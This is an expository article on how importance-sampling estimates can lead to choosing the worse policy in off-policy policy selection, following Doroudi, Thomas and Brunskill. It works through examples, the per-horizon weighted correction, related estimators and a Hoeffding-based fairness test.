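# Bias in policy selection by importance sampling, as analysed by Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill

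## Choosing a policy from logged data, and how an unbiased estimate can pick the wrong one

Off-policy policy selection is the problem of choosing between decision rules using data collected under a different rule. In a typical case, a school's tutoring software has used one rule for the past year to pick each student's next exercise. The school is considering two new rules for next term, one from a learning algorithm and one from an experienced teacher. It wants to know which teaches more before using either with students, but it has only the past year's logs.

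Importance sampling is a common tool for this. It reweights the old records to stand in for those a new rule would have produced, and for any single rule the resulting estimate is right on average. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill showed in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (2017) that deploying the rule with the higher estimate can still mean choosing the worse of two rules more than half the time, which is worse than choosing at random.

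The work exists in three versions. The first is a four-page extended abstract from the 2017 Multidisciplinary Conference on Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making, according to Thomas's publication list. (Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which software learns decision rules from rewards.) The full paper followed in August 2017 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in Sydney, where it won the Best Paper Award. UAI accepted 87 of the 282 papers it reviewed that year, according to the conference booklet, AUAI's *Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence* (2017). An abridged version came out in 2018 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), in a track for the best papers of sister conferences. This version has the simplest example, which is worked through below.

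### The estimates

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, which can include everything that has happened so far. A trajectory is one recorded run of observations, actions and rewards, such as one student's session. Its return is the sum of its rewards, and the value of a policy is the expected return when the software follows that policy. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the logs, and a candidate policy is one the school is considering for the future.

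If the school could run a candidate on $n$ students, it could simply average their returns $G_1,\dots,G_n$. This is the Monte Carlo estimate, and it is what a randomised trial computes for each of its arms:

$$\hat V_{MC}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n G_i$$

Last year's logs come from the wrong policy for that. Importance sampling (IS) corrects for the mismatch one trajectory at a time. Each trajectory gets an importance weight, which is the probability of its actions under the candidate $\pi_e$ divided by their probability under the behaviour policy $\pi_b$:

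$$w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\frac{\pi_e(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t})}$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is the action at step $t$ of trajectory $i$, $h_{i,t}$ is the record up to that point, and $T_i$ is the number of steps. Suppose the old software chose a hard exercise half the time and the candidate would choose one 80% of the time. A session of three hard exercises then has weight 1.6³, about 4.1, and a session of three easy ones has weight 0.4³, about 0.06. A given student is equally likely to get a given exercise right whichever policy chose it, so the probabilities of the student's answers cancel in the ratio. The school therefore needs no model of how students learn, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

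The IS estimate is the average of the weighted returns:

$$\hat V_{IS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_iG_i$$

The importance sampling estimate is unbiased because its weights cancel the behaviour policy's probabilities. A trajectory appears in the logs with its probability under the behaviour policy, and its return is weighted by its probability under the candidate policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. In expectation, each possible trajectory therefore contributes its return times its probability under the candidate, and these contributions add up to the candidate's value. This holds only if the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the candidate might take.

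Replacing every return $G_i$ with 1 in the same argument shows that the expected weight is exactly 1. The average weight in a large log should therefore be close to 1, and *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) lists this among its diagnostics for importance sampling. An average far below 1 suggests that the log lacks trajectories the candidate would often produce, while an average far above 1 suggests that a few heavily weighted trajectories appeared by chance or that the behaviour policy's probabilities are wrong.

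Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the total weight instead of by the number of trajectories:

$$\hat V_{WIS}=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the average weight in a log is 0.5, the IS estimate is too small by roughly half, and WIS corrects this. As a result, WIS usually has much lower variance. It also has some bias. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, put this bias at order $1/n$ in the typical case, so it shrinks as the sample grows but can matter in small samples. Both estimators are still in common use. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation* (2026) describes plain importance sampling as a cornerstone of practical evaluation and the weighted form as a standard tool.

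How many trajectories actually carry an estimate? The usual measure is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals $n$ when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single trajectory holds all the weight. In *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) describes a first attempt at estimating the chance that a software project overruns badly, in which 10,000 simulated projects had an effective sample size of about 4.9 and one of them held 43% of the weight. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 93.6 for a treatment policy evaluated on 44,894 stroke patients. That is 0.21% of the sample, far below the common rule of thumb of 10%. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. If the probabilities used to compute the weights are correct, a weight of $W$ or more occurs on average at most once in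 $W$ trajectories, so a weight that large in a sample of this size casts doubt on those probabilities.

### One logged step

The example in the IJCAI abridgement has two actions and single-step trajectories. Action a1 always gives a reward of 0.1, and action a2 always gives a reward of 1. The behaviour policy takes a1 with probability 0.9, and the candidate policy always takes a2. Anyone who knew the rewards would switch to the candidate, because its expected reward is 1, while the behaviour policy's is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19.

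Suppose the log contains one step. The candidate never takes a1, so a logged a1 has weight 0. A logged a2 has weight 1/0.1 = 10.

| Logged action | Probability | Estimate for the behaviour policy | IS estimate for the candidate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | behaviour policy |
| a2 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | candidate |

The candidate's estimate averages 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is the candidate's true value, so the estimate is unbiased. Yet it leads to the wrong choice 90% of the time. In the other 10%, the choice is right but the estimate is ten times too high, an extreme case of the winner's curse.

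More data helps, though slowly at first. In a log of up to 90 steps, a single a2 is enough to put the candidate ahead, so importance sampling chooses wrongly only when every logged action is a1. With $n$ steps, that has probability $0.9^n$. The probability is 0.53 at six steps, which is still worse than choosing at random, and 0.48 at seven. It takes 29 steps to bring the error below 5%.

Importance sampling can also pick the wrong policy from logs much longer than six observations, because the length needed depends on the behaviour policy. If that policy takes a2 with probability $p$, the log misses a2 entirely with probability $(1-p)^n$, which stays above one half until $n$ reaches roughly $0.69/p$. At $p$ = 0.01, that takes about 69 steps. The behaviour policy is also worse at $p$ = 0.01 than at $p$ = 0.1, because it takes the good action less often, so the gap between the two policies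 is wider but less likely to show up in the log. In sequential problems, $p$ is the probability of a whole trajectory. Doroudi and colleagues consider 50 steps with two actions each, where only one sequence of 50 actions has any value. If the behaviour policy picks between the actions at random, $p$ is 2⁻⁵⁰, and importance sampling needs more than 10¹⁴ trajectories before it chooses the better policy as often as a coin toss would. This case is extreme, since most real tasks offer partial rewards along the way, but it shows that a few thousand sessions are not always enough.

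### Why being right on average is not enough

An unbiased estimate equals the true value on average over many hypothetical logs. The school has only one log, and it chooses the policy with the higher estimate in that log. Its chance of choosing the better policy therefore depends on how often the difference between the estimates has the right sign.

In the one-step example, the candidate's estimate minus the behaviour policy's estimate is −0.1 nine times in ten and +9 otherwise. The mean is 0.81, which is the true gap, but the median is −0.1. This skew causes the error, because the rare large value makes the mean positive while the difference is usually negative. If the difference followed a bell curve with the same mean and the same standard deviation of 2.73, it would be positive about 62% of the time. Any symmetric distribution with a positive mean is positive at least half the time, however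 wide it is. The extended abstract attributed the problem to the large variance of importance sampling, while the later abridgement points to skew, which seems the better diagnosis. Variance and skew usually occur together, because both grow as the candidate moves away from the behaviour policy. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill find that the skew in longer tasks favours policies that collect rewards early and policies that produce short trajectories.

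Skewed returns can also make ordinary Monte Carlo estimates favour the worse policy more often than not. Doroudi and colleagues describe one policy that always earns a small reward $r$ and another that earns 1 with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, with $r$ below $p$ and $p$ below one half. The second policy has the higher value, but the first usually wins if each is tried once. Importance sampling weights can add skew even when the returns have none. In the one-step example, actually running each policy once could produce a tie but would never put the behaviour policy ahead.

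WIS can also lead to the wrong choice in this example. When the log contains an a2, the WIS estimate for the candidate is exactly 1, a clear improvement on 10. When it contains only a1, every weight is zero and the estimate is 0/0, so the analyst has to set its value by convention. Setting it to 0 leads to the same wrong choice as IS. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) uses 1/2 in its own experiments when this happens. Here, 1/2 is greater than 0.1, so the analyst would correctly select the candidate, but only because of the convention.

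The effective sample size is more useful here, because it equals the number of logged a2 actions. It is undefined if there are none, but as Owen remarks, no diagnostic is needed to see the problem in that case. Elvira and colleagues stress that the formula uses the weights but not the returns, so the same weights can work well for estimating one quantity and terribly for another. A log with a single a2 has an effective sample size of 1, yet its WIS estimate is perfect, only because a2 always gives the same return. The formula also never falls below 1, even when the true variance is infinite. A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one is weaker evidence that the estimate is reliable.

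### Consistency and fairness

Doroudi and colleagues want two properties from a selection rule. The first is consistency, which means that the rule should always select the policy with the largest value as the amount of logged data goes to infinity. Importance sampling has this property, provided the behaviour policy has some chance of taking every action the candidates might take. In the one-step example, the chance of error shrinks to zero as the log grows. But consistency only describes the limit, so it doesn't help the school with a log of 300 sessions.

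The second property, fairness, applies at every sample size. A selection rule is fair if, whenever it selects a policy, it is at least as likely to select the best one as any other. It is strictly fair if it is strictly more likely to select the best one. The definition covers only the cases where a rule selects a policy, so a fair rule may select none for some datasets.

This is a weak requirement. Tossing a coin between two policies is fair and so, as the authors note, is a rule that never names a policy. Drawing one of ten candidates at random is also fair, though it names a wrong policy 90% of the time. (The UAI paper also has an informal wording, under which the best policy must be more likely to be chosen than all the wrong ones together. The abridgement changed this to match the formal definition.) The definition also doesn't account for how much worse a wrong choice is. In the example,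 importance sampling is fair at seven logged steps, but it still has a 48% chance of keeping a policy worth 0.19 over one worth 1.

The negative result is strong because importance sampling fails to meet even a low standard. With one logged step, choosing by importance sampling yields a policy worth 0.27 on average, compared with 0.595 for choosing by coin toss.

In most writing on machine learning, "fair" concerns discrimination between groups of people, and the abridgement says explicitly that it uses the word differently. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill do see a possible link, since a selection rule that favours short-sighted policies might favour discriminatory ones in hiring, but they leave that for future work.

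The other meaning, which is closer in form, comes from *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* by Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016). They require that a learning algorithm, in any situation, never give one action a higher probability than another unless the first action's long-term reward is higher. They apply this to individual actions at every round of learning, because in their hiring example the applicants turned away during learning are real people. Doroudi and colleagues apply their requirement to a single choice between whole policies, after the data are in. Acting at random satisfies both requirements, but doing better is harder. Jabbari and colleagues prove that an algorithm under their exact requirement can need a number of steps exponential in the number of states to come close to optimal behaviour, since it must treat actions alike until it is confident which is better. A rule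 that selects from a fixed log can't gather more evidence, so it may have to decline to choose if it is to meet the requirement and do better than chance.

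## Policies that importance sampling wrongly favours, and a correction for trajectory length

In the one-step example, importance sampling chose wrongly when the log happened to lack a rare action. With longer trajectories, close matches to any candidate policy are rare, and the errors favour particular kinds of policy. Doroudi and colleagues use one small simulated task to show a bias towards early rewards and another to show a bias towards short trajectories.

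### Small rewards now or large rewards later

The first task is a chain of ten states, and each trajectory lasts 200 steps. Moving right gives no reward until the agent reaches the tenth state, where each further move right gives a reward of 10 and leaves the agent in place. Moving left gives a reward of 1 from any state but takes the agent back to the first. The behaviour policy moves left or right with equal probability. The myopic candidate moves left 99% of the time, and the far-sighted candidate moves right 99% of the time.

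The myopic candidate earns about 0.99 per step, for a value of 198. The far-sighted candidate earns 10 on every step that completes at least ten consecutive moves to the right. From the tenth step onwards, each step does so with probability 0.99¹⁰, about 0.904. Over 191 steps that gives 1,727, and the occasional moves to the left add 2, for a value near 1,729. Yet Doroudi and colleagues found that, with 1,000 logged trajectories, IS gave the myopic candidate the higher estimate about 60% of the time, and WIS did so about 95% of the time.

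The two candidates are equally far from the behaviour policy, so distance can't explain the preference. An action that matches a candidate's usual choice multiplies the trajectory's weight by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and any other action multiplies it by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. One extra match therefore makes a weight 99 times larger, and the best-matching trajectory usually determines the estimate by itself. Random behaviour matches about 100 of the 200 actions, and even the best of 1,000 trajectories matches only about 122. Its weight is roughly 10⁻⁹⁶, so both IS estimates are effectively zero.

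Which of these two tiny numbers is larger depends mostly on whether the most left-heavy trajectory has more left moves than the most right-heavy one has right moves, and either is equally likely to have more. The counts tie in about one log in eight, and importance sampling then usually selects the myopic candidate because its trajectory has the higher return. By this reasoning, the error rate should be a little above one half, roughly in line with the 60% in the simulations.

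WIS divides out the tiny weights, so each estimate is close to the return of the candidate's best-matching trajectory. For the myopic candidate, that trajectory has about 122 moves to the left and returns about 122. For the far-sighted candidate, it has about 78 moves to the left, worth 78, plus 10 for every consecutive move to the right after the ninth. The far-sighted candidate needs a run of about 14 moves to the right to get the higher estimate, and only about one such trajectory in twenty has one, which accounts for the 95%. WIS removes most of the noise from the comparison, so it selects the worse policy more consistently.

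The log contains enough information to choose correctly. In its 200,000 steps, the behaviour policy should reach the tenth state about 370 times and collect the reward of 10 about 187 times. Doroudi and colleagues point out that fitting a model to the data, or looking at it briefly, would reveal the pattern. Importance sampling misses it because it reweights only whole trajectories. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) similarly notes that a moderately large log of random actions should be enough to evaluate any policy, but that the variance of importance sampling still grows exponentially when the candidate policy is deterministic.

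Doroudi and colleagues describe the favoured policies as ones that obtain reward early. In this task, though, the small rewards arrive throughout the 200 steps. The more important difference seems to be that each small reward needs one matching action, while each large reward needs ten. A school might face the same problem when comparing a rule for drilling easy exercises with one for preparing students for a hard topic over many sessions.

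Checking the average weight would reveal the failure, since the average should be near 1 but is practically 0. A standard error computed from the log would not help, because weights that are all tiny also vary little.

### Good results in short trajectories only

The second task is harder to diagnose. Each trajectory has an equal chance of lasting 2 steps or 80. In the short ones, action X pays 1 and action Y pays nothing, and in the long ones it is the other way round. The behaviour policy again picks at random. Candidate πX takes X 99% of the time, and candidate πY takes Y 99% of the time. Doroudi and colleagues report these median estimates from 100 simulations, shown here beside the true values:

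| Candidate | True value | Monte Carlo | IS | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| πX | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.98 | 1.98 |
| πY | 39.61 | 39.52 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

The better policy is worth 28 times as much as the other, and both forms of importance sampling put it about 100 times lower. (The paper's text gives 1,000 trajectories per estimate and the table's caption gives 100. The derivation below leads to nearly the same medians either way.)

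Short trajectories cause no difficulty. A quarter of them match a candidate's preferred action twice and get a weight of 1.98², about 3.9, and the average weight among them is close to 1. They make up half of the log, so they contribute half of 1.98, or 0.99, to the estimate for πX and half of 0.02, or 0.01, to the estimate for πY. The IS estimates are almost exactly these values.

The long trajectories should add 0.4 for πX and 39.6 for πY, but they add practically nothing. Among 500 of them, the closest match agrees with the candidate policy on about 53 of 80 actions and has a weight near 10⁻³⁰. Nearly all the missing weight belongs to trajectories that match on at least 77 actions, and the behaviour policy produces such a trajectory about once in every 10¹⁹ long ones.

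WIS then divides by an average weight of about 0.5, which doubles both estimates. This correction works when the missing weight belongs to trajectories with returns similar to those in the sample, but here it belongs to the long trajectories, whose returns are completely different.

The problem arises because the weights can average 1 even when a typical weight is near 0. In this task, each step multiplies the weight by 1.98 or 0.02 with equal probability. The mean of these factors is 1, but their geometric mean is about 0.2, so a typical weight shrinks about fivefold with every step. More generally, Shen, Ma and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation* that whenever the two policies differ, the expected logarithm of the weight falls as the trajectory gets longer.

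The usual diagnostic, the effective sample size, does not reveal the problem, because it is about 130 out of 1,000 for both candidates, above the 10% rule of thumb. The average weight is more useful. It is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.04, which is far too low to be due to chance. Computing it separately by length shows that the problem is in the long trajectories, where it is almost 0, compared with about 1 for the short ones.

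This breakdown needs care when a policy can affect how long trajectories last. The expected weight among trajectories of a given length equals the probability of that length under the candidate policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. An average near 0 for long sessions could therefore mean that the candidate would produce few of them. But the overall average must still be close to 1, so this can explain a low average in one group only if other groups have averages far enough above 1 to compensate.

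### Estimating each length separately

The correction that Doroudi and colleagues propose is per-horizon weighted importance sampling (PHWIS). It computes a separate WIS estimate for each trajectory length $l$ and then combines them:

$$\hat V_{PHWIS}=\sum_{l} W_l\,\frac{\sum_{i:T_i=l}w_iG_i}{\sum_{i:T_i=l}w_i}$$

Long trajectories are now weighted only against others of the same length, so their small weights no longer matter. The difficulty is choosing $W_l$, the share of the final estimate given to trajectories of length $l$. Doroudi and colleagues consider three main versions.

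PHWIS-Behavior uses the fraction of logged trajectories with length $l$, which is appropriate when policies don't affect length. PHWIS-Evaluation uses the probability of length $l$ under the candidate. This is the ideal choice, but an analyst would not know it in practice, so it serves only as a benchmark. PHWIS-Estimated replaces it with a heuristic:

$$W_l=\frac{\sum_{i:T_i=l}w_i^{1/T_i}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

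The exponent $1/T_i$ turns the product of the ratios into their geometric mean, which puts trajectories of 2 steps and 80 steps on a comparable scale. Leaving out the exponent would give the ordinary WIS estimate of the length distribution. Doroudi and colleagues reject that estimate because it has the same high variance as WIS. Substituting it into the formula gives back WIS exactly, since the group totals cancel.

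Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill tested the three versions on the two-chain task, using 1,000 trajectories and eight lengths of the long chain, from 1 to 80. Candidate πY is better whenever the long chain has more than 2 steps. At a length of 20, IS and WIS already chose πX more often than πY. PHWIS-Behavior always chose the policy that would have been selected by running both candidates. PHWIS-Estimated did almost as well, with a small chance of error when both chains were short.

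These rankings are good even though the estimates are inaccurate. With long chains of 80 steps, the set-up implies that PHWIS-Behavior should estimate values of about 14.5 for πX and about 26.5 for πY, but the true values are 1.39 and 39.61. In the long group, each estimate is roughly the return of the best-matching trajectory, which follows the candidate on only 53 of 80 actions. That is enough to show which candidate does better in long trajectories, but not by how much.

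PHWIS also does not help in the ten-state chain. All trajectories there have 200 steps, so they form a single group and PHWIS-Behavior is identical to WIS, with the same 95% error rate.

### A problem with the Estimated weights

Both the UAI paper and the abridgement by Doroudi and colleagues print the Estimated weights with $\sum_i w_i$ as the denominator, so the weights do not generally sum to one. For the two-chain task with 80 steps, the weights are about 0.60 for the short group and 0.21 for the long group, a total of 0.81. This is harmless here because the total is about the same for both candidates, so it scales both estimates alike.

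In other logs the total can differ between candidates and change their order. A candidate that the log covers badly has a small $\sum_i w_i$, and dividing by a small number inflates its estimate. In the ten-state chain, an extreme case, the single group should have a weight of 1, but the printed formula gives about 10⁹⁷, and this weight is largest for the candidate whose closest match in the log is weakest. Dividing by $\sum_i w_i^{1/T_i}$ instead makes the weights sum to one and removes this effect. Neither version of the paper mentions the issue, so anyone implementing PHWIS-Estimated should check which denominator the code uses.

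### When the policy changes the length

In tutoring, a bad policy may cause students to leave early, so trajectory length depends on the policy. Doroudi and colleagues built a third task for this case. A trajectory that starts with action X ends with probability 0.05 after each action and lasts 20 steps on average, while one that starts with Y ends with probability 0.01 and lasts 100. Repeating the first action gives a reward of $r$ per step for X and 1 per step for Y, and switching gives no reward. The candidate policies πX and πY again take their preferred action 99% of the time. They have equal value at $r=5$, where the higher reward for X offsets its shorter trajectories.

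Doroudi and colleagues varied $r$ from 1 to 6 and reported that IS and WIS were unfair throughout, presumably meaning at values below 5, since πX is better above that. PHWIS-Behavior was fair only at $r=1$. PHWIS-Evaluation followed the on-policy comparison fairly well, with some errors at $r=4$. PHWIS-Estimated made some errors at $r=3$ and was unfair at $r=4$.

In that last failure, at $r=4$, the set-up gives πX a value of about 78 and πY about 98, so the usual choice, πX, loses about a fifth of the achievable reward. This is the only published test of PHWIS-Estimated in which policies affect length, and the abridgement calls for more work on finding good weights. The correction looks useful when something like a timetable fixes the length of a session, but there is little evidence for it when students can leave whenever they like.

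*Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) adopted PHWIS with the Behavior weights. It also gave a doubly robust version, which combines the weighted returns with predictions from a fitted model.

### Small groups and irrelevant decisions

Shen and colleagues object to PHWIS because it is difficult to estimate how long trajectories would last under the candidate policy, as the experiment with policy-dependent lengths suggests. They also note that WIS is biased in small samples, and splitting a log by length can produce many small samples.

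The second objection is especially serious for policy selection. If a group contains one trajectory, its weight cancels and the WIS estimate is that trajectory's return, whichever candidate policy is being evaluated. If every logged session has a different length, PHWIS-Behavior reduces to the average logged return, which is the same for every candidate. A log of 300 sessions with lengths between 5 and 200 steps would come close to this.

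Their alternative keeps the trajectories together and shortens the products of importance ratios. They call a state irrelevant if the expected future return is the same whichever action the policy takes there. Setting the ratio to 1 in every such state leaves the estimate unbiased and usually lowers its variance. In practice the analyst has to work out from the log which states are irrelevant. Shen and colleagues use a statistical test that compares weighted future returns after actions the candidate policy favours with those after other actions. They treat a state as irrelevant until the test shows a difference.

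With little data, the test will therefore discard many ratios that matter. If it discards all of them, every candidate's estimate is again the average logged return. The method also can't help in the two-chain task, where every action affects the reward. Shen and colleagues add that omitting ratios can introduce bias in either direction when a trajectory's length is closely tied to its return, which may well be true of tutoring.

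Their experiments compare root-mean-square errors over 200 trials, with 25 trajectories per trial in a small grid world and 50 in two standard control tasks:

| Task | IS | WIS | PHWIS | Irrelevant states dropped, weighted form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world with idle wandering | 6.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Cart Pole (balancing a pole) | 10,211 | 1,086 | 901 | 809 |
| Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) | 771 | 24.1 | 10.7 | 25.7 |

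The grid world results support their objection. The true value there is about 4.3, but PHWIS averaged −0.3 with little spread, so nearly all of its error was bias. But in Lunar Lander, PHWIS had the lowest error of the off-policy methods they tried, less than half the error of their own method. Neither method was more accurate in both environments, and these results don't measure how often either would choose the better of two policies.

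### Long trajectories in general

Long trajectories are a problem even when they all have the same length. In Doroudi and colleagues' tasks, with a 99% candidate policy and a random behaviour policy, the variance of a single weight after $T$ steps is 1.96ᵀ − 1, which is about 3 after 2 steps and more than 10²³ after 80. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) gave this exponential growth its usual name, the curse of horizon, in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*.

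One response is per-decision importance sampling, which weights each reward only by the ratios for actions up to that point, since later actions have no bearing on it. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, proved that the method's mean squared error can still grow as 2ᴴ, where H is the number of steps, and that WIS can need a number of trajectories that grows just as fast. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) gives a two-step example in which per-decision weighting doubles the variance, from 0.12 to 0.24.

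Guo and colleagues go further and keep only the $k$ most recent ratios for each reward, choosing $k$ to minimise an estimate of the error. This could work well on both tasks where ordinary importance sampling fails. In the two-chain task, $k=1$ is enough because each reward depends on one action, and in the ten-state chain, $k=10$ is enough. The 187 or so logged rewards of 10 would each get a weight of 1.98¹⁰, about 926, which gives an estimate near 1,730 for the far-sighted candidate. But the method must find a suitable $k$ from the same log, and Shen and colleagues consider its error estimates hard to get right.

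Liu and colleagues avoid the long product. They weight each logged step by how much more often the candidate would visit that state than the behaviour policy does, multiplied by the ratio for the action taken there. This works well in their simulations, but it requires the recorded state to contain everything relevant to what happens next. A tutoring log, for example, records a student's answers but not what the student knows. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that without fully observed states, the variance of generic methods, including doubly robust ones, still generally grows exponentially with the horizon.

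Bossens and Thomas (2022), in *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling*, drop ratios for states where the choice of action hardly matters, much as Shen and colleagues do. The gain depends on how many decisions are unimportant. In a simple task designed to contain many such states, the method reduced the mean squared error of IS from 0.30 to 0.003. In a simulated taxi task with an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, it reduced the error of WIS only from 8,234 to 7,949, while the method of Liu and colleagues had an error of 232.

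*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) studies a different way to reduce variance, which is to estimate the behaviour policy from the log even when its true probabilities are known. Using more of each trajectory's history in that estimate lowers the variance of ordinary importance sampling in large samples but adds bias in small ones. The paper's bound on this bias grows exponentially with the horizon.

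All five of these groups judged their estimators mainly by estimation error, which is a poor guide to selection. In the two-chain task, PHWIS-Behavior's estimate for each candidate is off by about 13, yet it still ranks them correctly. Some other papers measure selection directly. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) tested BayesDICE, which estimates a probability distribution over each candidate's value, on a two-armed bandit and a simulated robot arm. BayesDICE selected better policies than DualDICE, which uses state-visit ratios as Liu and colleagues do. *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2021) and *HOPE* (2023), which concerns e-learning and healthcare, also report rank correlation and regret, the value lost by deploying the selected policy instead of the best one.

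## Testing whether the data can support a choice

The school still needs to know whether its log is large enough to support a choice, whichever estimator it uses. Doroudi and colleagues derive a condition that the school can check before looking at any rewards. If the condition holds, plain importance sampling meets the fairness requirement by picking the better of two policies at least half the time. If it fails, their algorithm returns no policy.

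### Deriving the condition

The condition comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of independent, bounded quantities falls far from its expected value. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent, each between $a$ and $b$, with average $\bar X$. The inequality in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* is equivalent to

$$\Pr\left(\bar X\le \mathbb E[\bar X]-t\right)\le \exp\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{(b-a)^2}\right)$$

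Call the better candidate $\pi_1$, the other $\pi_2$, and the gap between their values $\Delta$. For each logged trajectory, take the difference between its two weighted returns:

$$X_i=w_{1,i}G_i-w_{2,i}G_i$$

The average of these differences is the IS estimate for $\pi_1$ minus the IS estimate for $\pi_2$. Both estimates are unbiased, so the expected value of this average is $\Delta$. Importance sampling can lead to the wrong choice only if the average is zero or less, which is at least $\Delta$ below its expected value, so $t=\Delta$.

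The range $b-a$ is the remaining ingredient. Doroudi and colleagues assume for simplicity that the smallest possible return is 0. $X_i$ can then be no larger than the largest weight times the largest return for $\pi_1$, and no smaller than minus the same product for $\pi_2$. The range is therefore at most

$$B=w_1^{\max}V_1^{\max}+w_2^{\max}V_2^{\max}$$

Here $V^{\max}$ is the largest return a policy could produce in one trajectory. Putting these into the inequality gives

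$$\Pr(\text{wrong choice})\le \exp\left(-\frac{2n\Delta^2}{B^2}\right)$$

The right-hand side is at most one half when $2n\Delta^2/B^2\ge\ln 2$, or equivalently when

$$B\le\Delta\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\ln 2}}$$

This is the paper's Theorem 6.2. Theorem 6.1 is the same result for a trial that runs each candidate on $n$ students. All the weights are then 1, so $B$ is the sum of the two largest returns. Neither theorem covers WIS or PHWIS, because a ratio of two sums is not an average of independent terms.

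### How much data the condition requires

Solving for $n$ gives a required sample of $(\ln 2/2)(B/\Delta)^2$. Suppose that each step offers two actions and a reward of at most 1, that the behaviour policy picks at random, and that each candidate takes its preferred action 99% of the time. A trajectory of $T$ steps then has a weight of at most $1.98^T$ and a return of at most $T$. For a gap of 1, the theorems require:

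| Steps | Largest weight | Logged trajectories | Trajectories per policy in a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 86 | 6 |
| 5 | 30.4 | 32,100 | 35 |
| 10 | 926 | 119 million | 139 |
| 20 | 858,000 | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 555 |

The number of logged trajectories required is the number required for a trial multiplied by the square of the largest weight. That number grows partly because the gap stays at 1 while the largest return rises, but even a gap of 2 at 10 steps would require about 30 million trajectories.

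Logs of this size guarantee fairness, but importance sampling may be fair with far fewer steps. In the one-step example from the IJCAI abridgement, $B$ is 10 + 1 = 11 and the gap is 0.81, so the theorem guarantees fairness with 64 or more logged steps, but importance sampling is fair with seven or more.

In the paper's 50-step case, where only one sequence of actions is valuable, importance sampling actually needs about 7.8 × 10¹⁴ trajectories to be fair. That number comes from a direct calculation, whereas Theorem 6.2 would require about 4 × 10²⁹.

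Hoeffding's inequality is loose here because it uses only the range. It must also hold for quantities that are often near both extremes, whereas most importance weights are close to zero and the largest are very rare. Doroudi and colleagues note that other inequalities would give conditions of a similar form. Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance, would lower the requirement in the table from 32,100 to about 2,100 at 5 steps, and from 119 million to about 237,000 at 10 steps.

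Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, had already shown that Hoeffding's inequality can give very loose bounds with importance weights. They used 100,000 trajectories from a simulated car that must climb out of a valley, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 on a value that cannot be negative. Their method caps each weighted return at a threshold, which can only lower the expected value, and then uses the sample variance. This gave a lower bound of 0.154.

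Adding the two candidates' ranges also requires more data than necessary when the candidates are similar. Suppose both prefer the same action, one taking it 99% of the time and the other 95%. Over five steps, their weights rise and fall together, and the true range of $X_i$ is about an eighth of $B$. Using the true range would make the required log about 68 times smaller for the same gap. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024) similarly point out in *Δ-OPE* that a positive correlation between two estimates lowers the variance of their difference. In their simulations of one-step recommendations, estimating the difference directly detected real differences more often than checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlapped.

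A better inequality could slow the exponential growth in the number of trajectories needed, but it couldn't stop that growth in the worst case without further assumptions about the task. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that selecting a policy can be as hard as estimating its value. They add a candidate with a known reward and use the selection rule to compare it with the policy of interest. Repeating the comparison with different known rewards narrows down the policy's value, so a good selection rule would also be a good estimator. Any method that reliably finds a nearly best policy therefore needs, in some environments, a number of trajectories that grows roughly as $A^{H-1}$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps. With two actions, this number roughly doubles with each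 extra step, while the Hoeffding requirement roughly quadruples.

### Algorithm 1 and the choice of an assumed gap

The school doesn't know $\Delta$, so Algorithm 1 takes an assumed gap $\varepsilon$ instead, together with an error probability $\delta$. It checks whether

$$B\le\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\ln(1/\delta)}}$$

If so, the algorithm returns the policy with the higher IS estimate; otherwise it returns "No Fair Comparison". The check uses the policies, the largest returns and the size of the log, but none of the logged rewards. For a given pair of policies and log size, the algorithm therefore either always returns a policy or never does.

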